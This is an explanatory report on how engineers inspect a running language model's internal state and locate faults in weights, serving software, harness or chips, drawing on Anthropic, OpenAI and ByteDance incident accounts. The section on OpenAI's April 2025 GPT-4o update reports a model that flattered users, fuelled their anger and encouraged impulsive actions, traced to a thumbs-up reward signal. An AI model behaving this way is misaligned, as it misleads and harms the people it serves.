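# Inspecting the Internal State of a Running AI System

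## What there is to inspect in a running model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of words, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Another program picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. Companies run such models on servers to answer customers, write code and operate other software. When a model makes a mistake, such as promising a customer a refund that the company does not offer, the operator usually has the prompt and the reply on file. These records show the behaviour the customer complained about, but often do not show what caused it.

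A neural network is a set of numbers on a computer. According to a survey of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whoever has the computer can see the simulated neurons, the connections between them and which neurons activate during an answer. Interpreting them is much harder. Researchers first hoped to match each neuron with one concept, but soon found that no such match existed. Still, the operator can copy and change the numbers.

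The internal state of a running system is everything it holds besides its visible input and output: the weights, the activations, the KV cache and the context the harness stores. These terms are easiest to explain by following one request.

### From a prompt to the next word

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool for copying numbers out of a running model, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model was given the unfinished sentence "While John and Mary were working at the office, John gave a notebook to" and correctly continued with "Mary".

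Software first splits such a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table, and in this model each vector is 1,024 numbers long. The table is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that stay fixed while the model runs. Every vector the model then computes at one layer for one token is an activation.

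Qwen3-0.6B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token alone. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. If *r* is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling:

*r′* = *r* + Attention(*r*, earlier tokens)

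*r″* = *r′* + MLP(*r′*)

This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it is the sum of its starting value and 56 additions, two per layer. It is convenient to copy because one vector at layer 15 contains the total of what all earlier parts contributed to that token.

Attention uses three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, of which Qwen3-0.6B has 16 per layer. Yu and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that, at the second "John", put its weight on the first "John". Another head, in layer 19, put its weight on "While" from every position in the sentence, although "While" has no bearing on who gets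 the notebook. Earlier research had described both patterns in other models. The second pattern can mislead someone reading activations for the first time, because a large number can appear in a place that has little to do with the answer.

From the last token's final vector the model computes the logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary (roughly 150,000 in Qwen3). The serving software converts these into probabilities:

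*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a setting called temperature. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is the step called sampling. At temperature zero, by convention, it simply takes the token with the highest score. Suppose, to invent some figures, that "Mary" has a logit of 12, "John" has 10 and all others are negligible. At *T* = 1 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so roughly one reply in eight hands the notebook to John. At *T* = 0.5 it is about one in fifty-six. The weights and the logits are the same in both cases, so a wrong word in the output does not yet point to anything wrong in the network.

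The chosen token joins the sequence, and the model runs again to produce the next one. It needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which cannot have changed because each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server therefore stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value") and runs only the new token through the layers. The first pass, called prefill, produces activations for the whole prompt at once, and each later pass, called a decode step, produces them for one token.

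### Many users, and the program around the model

A model in service usually handles several requests at once. The chip must fetch the weights from memory for every pass, and one fetch can serve many users, so the server groups their requests into a batch and computes them together, adding new requests as old ones finish. The engines that do this, such as the open-source vLLM, also schedule the passes, divide up the memory for the KV cache and call the kernels, the compiled routines that do the arithmetic on the chip. These engines, together with routing, sampling and the chips, make up the serving stack.

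Requests in a batch share the chip's time and memory, but attention for one user covers only that user's tokens, so the requests do not mix. Their activations are stored side by side in the same arrays, so an engineer investigating one complaint must know which rows belong to that request. Yu and colleagues keep a separate list on the CPU that records the request, token range and place in the model for each copied set of activations. Their software matches the list to the activations once they have left the chip. If the model is spread over several chips, each chip holds only part of the activations, and the engineer has to reassemble them from labelled pieces. The usual monitoring tools help little with this because they report the server's memory use, response times and errors, and record little about the model's intermediate results.

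The harness is the program outside the serving stack that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It puts the operator's instructions before the user's question, adds the conversation so far and lists the tools that the model may use. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a database search, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In long sessions it may shorten or summarise the older parts, and some harnesses keep notes in files. The network itself retains nothing of a conversation between calls, so it can use only what the harness sends again or the server has cached. If a note is out of date, the model may repeat the error even though every layer is working as trained.

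### How long each part lasts

These parts of the state have very different lifetimes. The sizes in the table are simple arithmetic for Qwen3-0.6B, at 16 bits per number.

| Part of the state | How long it lasts | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the operator loads another version | 1.2 GB |
| Harness context | A session, or longer if the harness saves it to a file | A few bytes per token |
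| KV cache | A request or a session, until the server needs the memory | 115 KB per token |
| Activations | Until the chip reuses the memory, usually well under a second | 57 KB per token for one residual-stream vector per layer |
| Logits | One sampling step | 300 KB per generated token |

In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used as test traffic, the average prompt has 211 tokens and the average reply has 549. An exchange of that length is a few kilobytes of text, but its residual stream, with one copy per layer, takes up about 44 MB even in a very small model. Including queries, keys, values and MLP activations would multiply that figure. Operators therefore have good reason not to store activations, which are lost unless someone has arranged beforehand to copy them. An engineer who has kept the weights and the recorded tokens can recompute the activations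 on a copy of the model, because the two determine the activations, apart from rounding.

The lifetime of a piece of state also determines how far a change to it reaches. An edit to the weights affects every user served by that copy of the model. An edit to the harness's notes affects every user whose sessions load them. An edit to one activation affects the rest of the reply, even though the vector itself is gone a moment later, because later layers compute their keys and values from the altered vector, the server caches these, and every subsequent token draws on them.

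### Reading and intervention

Reading a language model's internal state means copying it without changing it, while intervention means changing it on purpose, to test a diagnosis or correct behaviour. This distinction long predates language models. In *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*, LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987) divided all operations on shared data into reads, which leave an object's state unchanged, and writes, which alter it.

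Engineers can read or change a vector with a hook, a piece of code inside the model's computation. At a reading hook in the software by Yu and colleagues, the chip copies the vector into a separate buffer and passes the original on to the next operation. Mathematically, the hook is the function *f*(*x*) = *x*. Copying a number does not alter it, whereas measuring a quantum particle can alter the particle. If reading disturbs a model at all, the cause must be how engineers implemented the copying.

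A hook can change a model's output by causing extra rounding. Compilers speed up a model by fusing several operations into a single kernel, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fastest memory, often at 32-bit precision. A hook between two such operations forces the chip to write the intermediate result out in the model's 16-bit storage format. In the common format bfloat16, 1.238 becomes 1.234375, and the next operation uses the rounded value. Yu and colleagues tried hooks at many points in a layer of Qwen3-0.6B under vLLM and found that most left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit. The differences are tiny, but if two candidate tokens have almost equal logits, they can reverse which one ranks higher. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, the rest of the reply may then differ too.

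Copying also uses time and memory that the chip's owner has budgeted for users, and badly designed hooks slow a server severely. Some numbers can't be copied in normal operation. For example, modern attention kernels process the attention weights in small blocks and never write the full set to memory. Yu and colleagues had to switch to a plainer implementation of attention to record the heads that dealt with John and Mary. An engineer who does the same on a faulty system is inspecting a slightly different program from the one that failed.

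Reading a model's internal state also doesn't show which parts of it the output depended on. The capture of the John and Mary sentence shows which tokens two attention heads attended to, but not whether the answer "Mary" depended on either head. Testing this requires an intervention, such as setting a head's output to zero and checking whether the model still answers "Mary".

### The observer effect in ordinary software

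Programmers have worried for decades that their tools might hide the faults they were looking for. By 1983 they had a joking name, "heisenbug", for a fault that disappears or changes when someone tries to study it. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray used the word in a study of system failures. He mainly emphasized that such faults are transient and usually do not return when the program is restarted or the operation is retried. He added that someone looking for the bug may disturb the situation just enough to make it disappear.

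In *A debugger for concurrent programs*, Gait (1985) studied programs whose parts run side by side and have to wait for one another. He used the term "probe effect" for the possibility that the debugger itself masks errors in this coordination, presumably because it shifts the timing. The effect did not keep him from locating the errors he had planted in his examples. His concern still applies to language models, because the software that serves them is also concurrent. A hook that delays one pass may change which requests share the next batch, and in 2025 Anthropic's engineers encountered a bug that behaved differently when debugging tools were on.

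LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey proposed to remedy this by making recording affect performance so little that it could stay on during every run. They argued that this was necessary because nobody can predict which run will need study. If recording is always on, engineers at least examine the same kind of run as the one that failed.

In work on language models, "probe" has another meaning, which this report uses from here on. A probe in this sense is a small classifier, trained on activations, that detects one specific condition, such as a user's request for something dangerous. An "observer effect" is any change in a system's output, speed or behavior that inspection causes.

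### What it means to destabilise a model

Destabilising a model through inspection can mean quite different harms. The mildest is that the model produces different tokens than it would have without the inspection, given the same prompt and settings. The user may never notice, and the new reply may be as good as the old. But the change can be serious for an engineer, because the fault they are looking for may not occur in the inspected run. Rounding at a hook can change the output, and so can any intervention.

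The server can also slow down or fail. This affects even people whose requests nobody is inspecting, because all requests in a batch wait for the same pass and share the same memory. The model's computations can be exactly right and still finish late.

The most serious harm is that the model loses abilities or coherence, so that it writes nonsense or fails at tasks unrelated to the one under study. Intervention can cause this, but reading alone cannot, because it leaves the weights and activations unchanged. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an imagined attempt to remove the concept "cat" from a finished model. The model may still reach the concept through related ones, such as cats as a metaphor or some odd kind of dog. Blocking those routes too damages the model's handling of dogs and everything else involved, and by the time the concept is 90 percent gone the model is probably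 useless. The example includes no measurements, so it explains how damage could spread but not how often it does. The risk also depends on the size of the change and how long it lasts. An engineer who has edited an activation can discard the session, whereas an edit to the weights remains until someone restores the old version.

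## Deciding whether the fault lies in the model or around it

Hooks and interventions help only if the fault is in the network's own computation. A wrong answer can also come from the serving stack, a defective chip or the harness. The first step in a diagnosis is therefore to determine whether the fault lies in one of these or in the weights, by changing one at a time and keeping the others the same. This doesn't require access to activations and is usually much less work than reading them.

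If the fault is in the weights, every correct copy of the model shows it on every platform, from the day the operator loads the new version. Loading the previous version should remove it. A fault in the serving stack tends to affect only some servers and often begins with a software release. To check for one, the engineer runs the same model on a second platform or undoes the release. A defective chip causes errors on one machine, and they should stop when the engineer moves the work to another machine. To test the harness, the engineer sends the question to the model without the harness's instructions, tools and stored history.

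Real incidents are harder to diagnose because several faults can overlap and one piece of software can hide a fault in another. Both happened in the summer of 2025 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the model.

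Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own programming interface (API) or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The company aims for the same quality everywhere, so a difference in quality between platforms is evidence that something other than the weights is at fault.

The earliest bug was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

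The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to get the follow-up questions too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A fault in the weights would not have left one platform's customers almost unaffected. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to all platforms on 18 September.

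A second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back. The cloud platforms were not affected. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which is possible because a program can recognise them easily, unlike a slightly worse answer.

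### How a workaround hid the top-k bug

The remaining bug was in the sampling code and took the most effort to explain. Claude's servers use top-p sampling. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, keep the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draw only from those. Ranking is slow on TPUs because the model is split across many chips, and so are the probabilities. Anthropic therefore used a faster operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens but can make errors among the least probable of them. These errors should hardly affect the text.

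In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when they should always have picked it. They added a workaround for this case and later traced the cause to mixed precision. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector processor natively uses 32 bits, and the compiler, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable were comparing slightly different numbers. To use invented figures, if one operation records the highest probability as 0.501 and another rounds it to 0.5, a filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 discards the most probable token.

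In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August), the engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem. They removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem that made it necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary CPUs.

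Engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and rolled the change back there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so they rolled it back there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. They then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more operations to 32 bits.

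The bug's behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It also changed with whether debugging tools were on, which is an example of the observer effect in a large commercial service. Anthropic did not explain why the tools mattered, but they probably altered the program that the compiler produced, as a hook does when it separates two fused operations. Correct answers with the tools on would therefore not have shown that the servers were healthy.

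Inspecting activations would not have revealed this bug either, because the error arose after the network had finished computing. Engineers could undo the release without inspecting the network's internal state, and on Sonnet 4 they could do so without first reproducing the bug there.

### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, had engineers try the model by hand, and deployed first to a small "canary" group. None of this caught the faults. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may hardly change the score on a benchmark that grades the final result.

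The evaluations were also too noisy. On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that normally gets 80% would vary by about 1.3 percentage points between runs by chance alone. If 0.8% of requests reached the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would drop by only 0.6 points. A benchmark run on a separate test server would not pass through the faulty routing at all. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, and it has developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

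Privacy controls slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The controls protect users' privacy, but the same users also wait longer for a repair. Anthropic proposes better tools for handling the reports that users choose to send, which would leave the restriction in place.

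When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine. Rolling back a change takes little effort, but engineers must first suspect the right one.

### Faults in the harness

In spring 2026, Anthropic again received complaints about declining quality, this time from users of Claude Code and two related products. These products call the same models that API customers use, but the API was unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the harness, the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced the complaints to three changes in that software.

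One was a deliberate change to a setting. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The model had less time to think, but nothing had malfunctioned at any level.

A bug followed on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to clear old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. The server would have dropped the session's cached prompt by then anyway. Instead, the program cleared old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. As Claude lost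 the record of its reasons, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the prompt, which prevented the server from reusing its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

This bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It occurred only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the surrounding repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug with this context, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

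A harness keeps its state as text, which makes faults like this unusually easy for outsiders to study. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although that account does not confirm all of her claims. Laurenzo learned this without access to the model's weights or activations, but her audit alone could not establish whether the harness was losing information or the model had become worse.

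The last change, made on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt, the harness's standing instructions. It told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Removing single lines let the engineers trace the fault to this instruction, while removing the whole harness would have shown only that the fault was somewhere in it.

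### A fault trained into the weights

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Every server was running the model as intended. The behaviour came with the new weights, and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old ones.

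According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. A rollback is the simplest test of the weights, but it was a large operation for a service that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week.

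A patch can work even when the fault is somewhere other than where the patch is applied. OpenAI's system-prompt change reduced flattery that came from the weights, just as Anthropic's December workaround had suppressed a bug in approximate top-k that nobody yet knew about. If OpenAI's engineers had tested the patched model without the harness, the flattery would have become worse, suggesting that the fault was not in the harness.

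OpenAI is less certain about what caused the fault than about where it lay. After a model has learned from text and examples, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the first days, likewise blames too much attention to short-term feedback. But the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI called its view an early assessment. Rolling back all the changes at once shows that the fault came with the update, but not which change caused it. To find out, developers would have to retrain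 the model without each change in turn or look for evidence inside it, since researchers can sometimes use activations to find the training data responsible.

The evaluations failed here for a different reason than at Anthropic. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Trials with users measure, among other things, how often they click thumbs-up. If those clicks had helped teach the model to flatter, a high score in the trial was partly a symptom of the fault. A larger or longer trial would have reduced the noise but still produced a misleading result.

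### Chips that return wrong results without an error

Hardware is the hardest of the four places to check because a defective chip may return a wrong result without reporting an error, and the software then continues with that result. This is called silent data corruption. It often comes from flaws in the silicon and may appear only with certain inputs, voltages or temperatures.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data because of defects that manufacturers' tests missed. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, and the paper treats these figures as lower bounds. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate in its own fleet, about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a service running on 10,000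 chips would probably have about ten faulty ones.

Most of these chips work correctly nearly all the time. Mitra and colleagues found that the median defective processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking. That rate is much higher than the rate of random errors caused by radiation, but it is only about one wrong output per fifty days of continuous checking. An engineer who reruns a failed request once on the same machine and gets a good answer therefore learns very little about the chip.

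Meta warns that one such device in a user-facing service can give thousands of people wrong results, and that the corruption can bypass privacy or integrity rules because it isn't limited to harmless values. Anomaly detectors catch large errors fairly easily, but small ones can take hundreds of engineers to trace, and the affected cluster can't be used until they find the faulty machine.

Hardware faults also resemble software bugs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the clusters on which ByteDance trains its models. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. In the first two, the loss, which measures the model's error during training, jumped suddenly. The next two ran normally, but later runs failed again, at different steps each time. An ordinary coding error would usually strike at the same point, so the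 engineers suspected hardware, and they were right. Erratic failure is only weak evidence of a hardware fault, however, because Anthropic's top-k bug, a software fault, was just as erratic.

A better test is whether the failure stays with the machine. Zheng and colleagues make training fully repeatable by fixing the random seeds and the order of calculations and messages, so that healthy machines produce identical bits. They then give two groups of machines the same work and compare short digests of the results. If the digests differ, they repeat the work on a healthy reference group until they find the first wrong tensor and the GPU that produced it. Repeatability changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The method had identified 40 defective GPUs by publication. Serving systems are rarely repeatable in this way, and rounding and changing batches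 can make even two healthy servers produce different results.

Inspection can also hide hardware faults. When Zheng and colleagues heavily instrumented the computation on defective GPUs, the error rate of two of them fell, and invalid numbers appeared that had been absent from the original run. They suspect that the extra code altered the timing on the chip. Restarting a machine can hide a fault too. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance that passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later with the same fault. It is safer to move the work to another machine and keep the suspect one out of service until someone has confirmed or ruled out a defect.

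### Testing machines in and out of service

Operators can find bad chips before users do by testing machines while they are out of service or while they work. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes two ways to test machines that are out of service. Testing machines already idle for maintenance takes up almost no capacity, but coverage depends on how often each machine needs maintenance. Withdrawing machines on a schedule, for example every 15 days, gives regular coverage but adds downtime. VentureBeat reported that Meta mostly tests during maintenance and quarantines machines that fail.

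Meta (2022) compared this approach with in-service testing over more than three years of operation. Its out-of-service tool, Fleetscanner, can use a whole machine for its tests but, Meta later reported, takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Its in-service tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Speed matters because chips go bad with use. In Zheng and colleagues' ByteDance data, testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and about 40% appeared around a year after deployment. A newly defective chip could serve users for up to two months before Fleetscanner next tested it.

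It is harder to say whether in-service testing also finds more defects. Mitra and colleagues report that, on one Google platform, tests just before deployment caught 12% of defective machines and later tests, in and out of service combined, caught 29%. Following up crashes and other suspicious events caught 49%, and checks inside users' own software caught the rest. The 29% is not broken down by kind of test, so it doesn't show whether in-service or out-of-service tests found more.

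Lei and colleagues compared the manufacturer's offline diagnostics with checks during actual training on eight ByteDance machines with known faults. The offline diagnostics ran for hours and found two of the machines, while the checks during training found all eight. The researchers acknowledge that this exaggerates the advantage of checking during training, because all eight machines had passed offline screening before they joined the cluster, and that screening had already removed the ones with easily detected faults. Another study they cite found an offline detection rate of about 70%, while the offline tools Zheng and colleagues tried on their own defective GPUs caught between 20% and 37.5%. Offline tests therefore seem useful as a first filter, but passing one is weak evidence that a machine already under suspicion is sound.

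The in-service checks rely on a simple piece of algebra. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, *C* = *AB*. If **1** is a column of ones, then:

*C***1** = *A*(*B***1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished result, and the right side reaches the same sums by a much shorter calculation. If the two differ by more than rounding can explain, the system saves a small part of the data, repeats the suspicious calculation when the chip is idle, and compares the results bit for bit. Other checks compare calculations that training performs twice anyway. Over 35 million GPU-hours, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and the checks reduced speed by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. Another alarm came from a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory, so a bit mismatch does not prove that the chip is defective.

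These figures come from training, and a server that answers users has fewer duplicate calculations to compare. For such servers, Meta describes a check that records the usual distribution of each neuron's outputs and flags departures from it. Because the check takes a lot of computation, it can be run on a sample of requests. An unusual prompt could also cause a departure, so a flagged request would still need to be rerun on another machine.

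If a faulty chip corrupts a model's weights during training, replacing the chip afterwards may not fix the model, because the errors remain in the weights and appear on every machine that runs it. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, a technical report from 2025, mentions occasional loss spikes caused by a single faulty GPU. Engineers could see those spikes, but other errors are harder to notice. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small models, of 124 and 135 million weights. Errors in the queries and keys of the attention layers barely changed the loss when they occurred, but left the largest deviation at the end of training. The researchers injected errors heavily, altering 100,000 numbers in each affected step, so the experiment shows which errors last but not how often they occur.

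### Matching symptoms to places

The table gives a first test for each common symptom. A positive result narrows the search but does not rule out a second fault. A fault that disappears when engineers switch on their tools may still be present.

| Symptom | Likely location | First test |
|---|---|---|
| The same bad behaviour on all platforms, starting with a new model version | Weights | Restore the previous version |
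| Worse answers for some users or on one platform | Serving stack, especially routing | Send the same prompts to another platform or group of servers |
| Characters from the wrong script, or glaring syntax errors | Serving stack, especially sampling | Undo the latest release |
| Failures that change with batch size or when debugging tools are on | Serving stack, especially compiled kernels; possibly a chip | With the tools off, undo the latest release, then try another type of chip |
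| Forgetfulness or repetition in one product while the API works normally | Harness, especially stored history | Send the full conversation directly to the model |
| Lower quality after a change to the standing instructions | Harness, especially the system prompt | Remove the new lines one at a time |
| Irregular crashes or wrong numbers on one machine | Hardware | Move the work to another machine and quarantine the first |

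## Reproducing the fault on a copy

If the fault seems to be in the weights, or the engineer can't find it anywhere else, the safest place to read activations is a copy of the model on a machine that serves no customers. A slow hook won't delay anyone using the service. The engineer can repeat a run as often as necessary, switch to the plainer attention code that exposes the attention weights, and discard the session after an intervention. Using a copy removes the risk to the service, but the privacy risk remains because the copy still has to process the user's recorded conversation.

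### How replay works

In a replay, the engineer joins the recorded prompt and reply into one input and runs the model over it in a single prefill pass, while hooks copy the activations. These activations match those from the live session, apart from rounding, because later tokens do not affect earlier ones. The model also produces logits at every position, but the engineer does not sample from them because the next token is already in the record.

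A server runs the model 549 times to write the average ShareGPT reply of 549 tokens, but a replay runs it only once, on 760 tokens. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking whether a server ran a model correctly.

Asking the copy the original question again is a weaker test, because even at temperature zero the copy may write a different reply without the fault.

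### What the server must have logged

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, a system for making servers repeatable, list everything that an output depends on:

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* is the sampling seed (the number that starts the random number generator), and *M* is the model's code and weights. *D* is the deployment, including the engine's version, the type of chip and the way the model is split across chips. *T* is a set of kernel choices that the system holds fixed, and *B* is the state of the batch, including the other requests in it and how much of the prompt was already in the cache. A replay needs only the tokens and the weights. The other entries matter when the engineer wants to know whether the server itself caused an error.

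| What to log | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| Token numbers of the full prompt, as the harness sent it | The transcript on the user's screen may omit instructions, tool results or deleted history |
| Token numbers of the reply | Splitting the text again can produce different tokens |
| Model version and numerical precision | A compressed version of the same model computes different activations |
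| Engine version and kernel settings | Different software rounds differently |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed | Without them, an unlucky draw looks like a sampling bug |
| Type and number of chips, and which machines | A defective chip affects only its own machine |
| Route, batch size and cache reuse at each step | Some faults appear only under a certain load |
| Probability the server gave each chosen token | The engineer can compare it with the copy's |

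Each probability fits in four bytes, so the last row adds about 2 KB to an average reply, far less than stored activations would.

Software versions are easy to overlook because two engines can produce identical text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares the token probabilities of several engines with those of a reference implementation, using only the part of each reply before the texts diverge. The probabilities still differed, and more so for reasoning models. Some serving methods, such as speculative decoding, need extra records. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large one accepts or replaces them. To check the sampling afterwards, Karvonen and colleagues would need the server to record whether each token was accepted or replaced.

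### Why the same prompt can give different replies at temperature zero

At temperature zero chance should play no part in the choice of a token. But the logits themselves can vary, because a computer's sums depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) illustrates this with two lines of Python:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

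The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, too few to store 1e20 + 0.1, so the first line loses the 0.1 before the subtraction. The second line cancels the large numbers first and keeps the 0.1. The same lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different results for the same input because the batch size changes how the GPU adds numbers. When a batch has many requests, each core can add up all the numbers for one result by itself. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. The kernels in a normal forward pass don't add results in the unpredictable order in which cores finish, though this is a common explanation for the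 differences. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical bits every time.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and does the same with each remaining 4, so it ends at 1000. Two cores that take two numbers each get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010. Both results are legitimate roundings of 1012. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the difference looks random to them.

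Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103 they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City".

Once two runs produce different tokens, their texts rarely match again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama 3.1 8B and then repeated them on a server that grouped them into batches. In a typical request, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost no consecutive tokens matched after it. Replay avoids this by giving the copy the recorded tokens, so a rounding difference at one position can't change the text at the next.

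Load can change the substance of an answer too. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the engine SGLang at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A user may therefore get a wrong answer to a problem that the same server would have solved correctly under a different load, even though overall accuracy barely changes.

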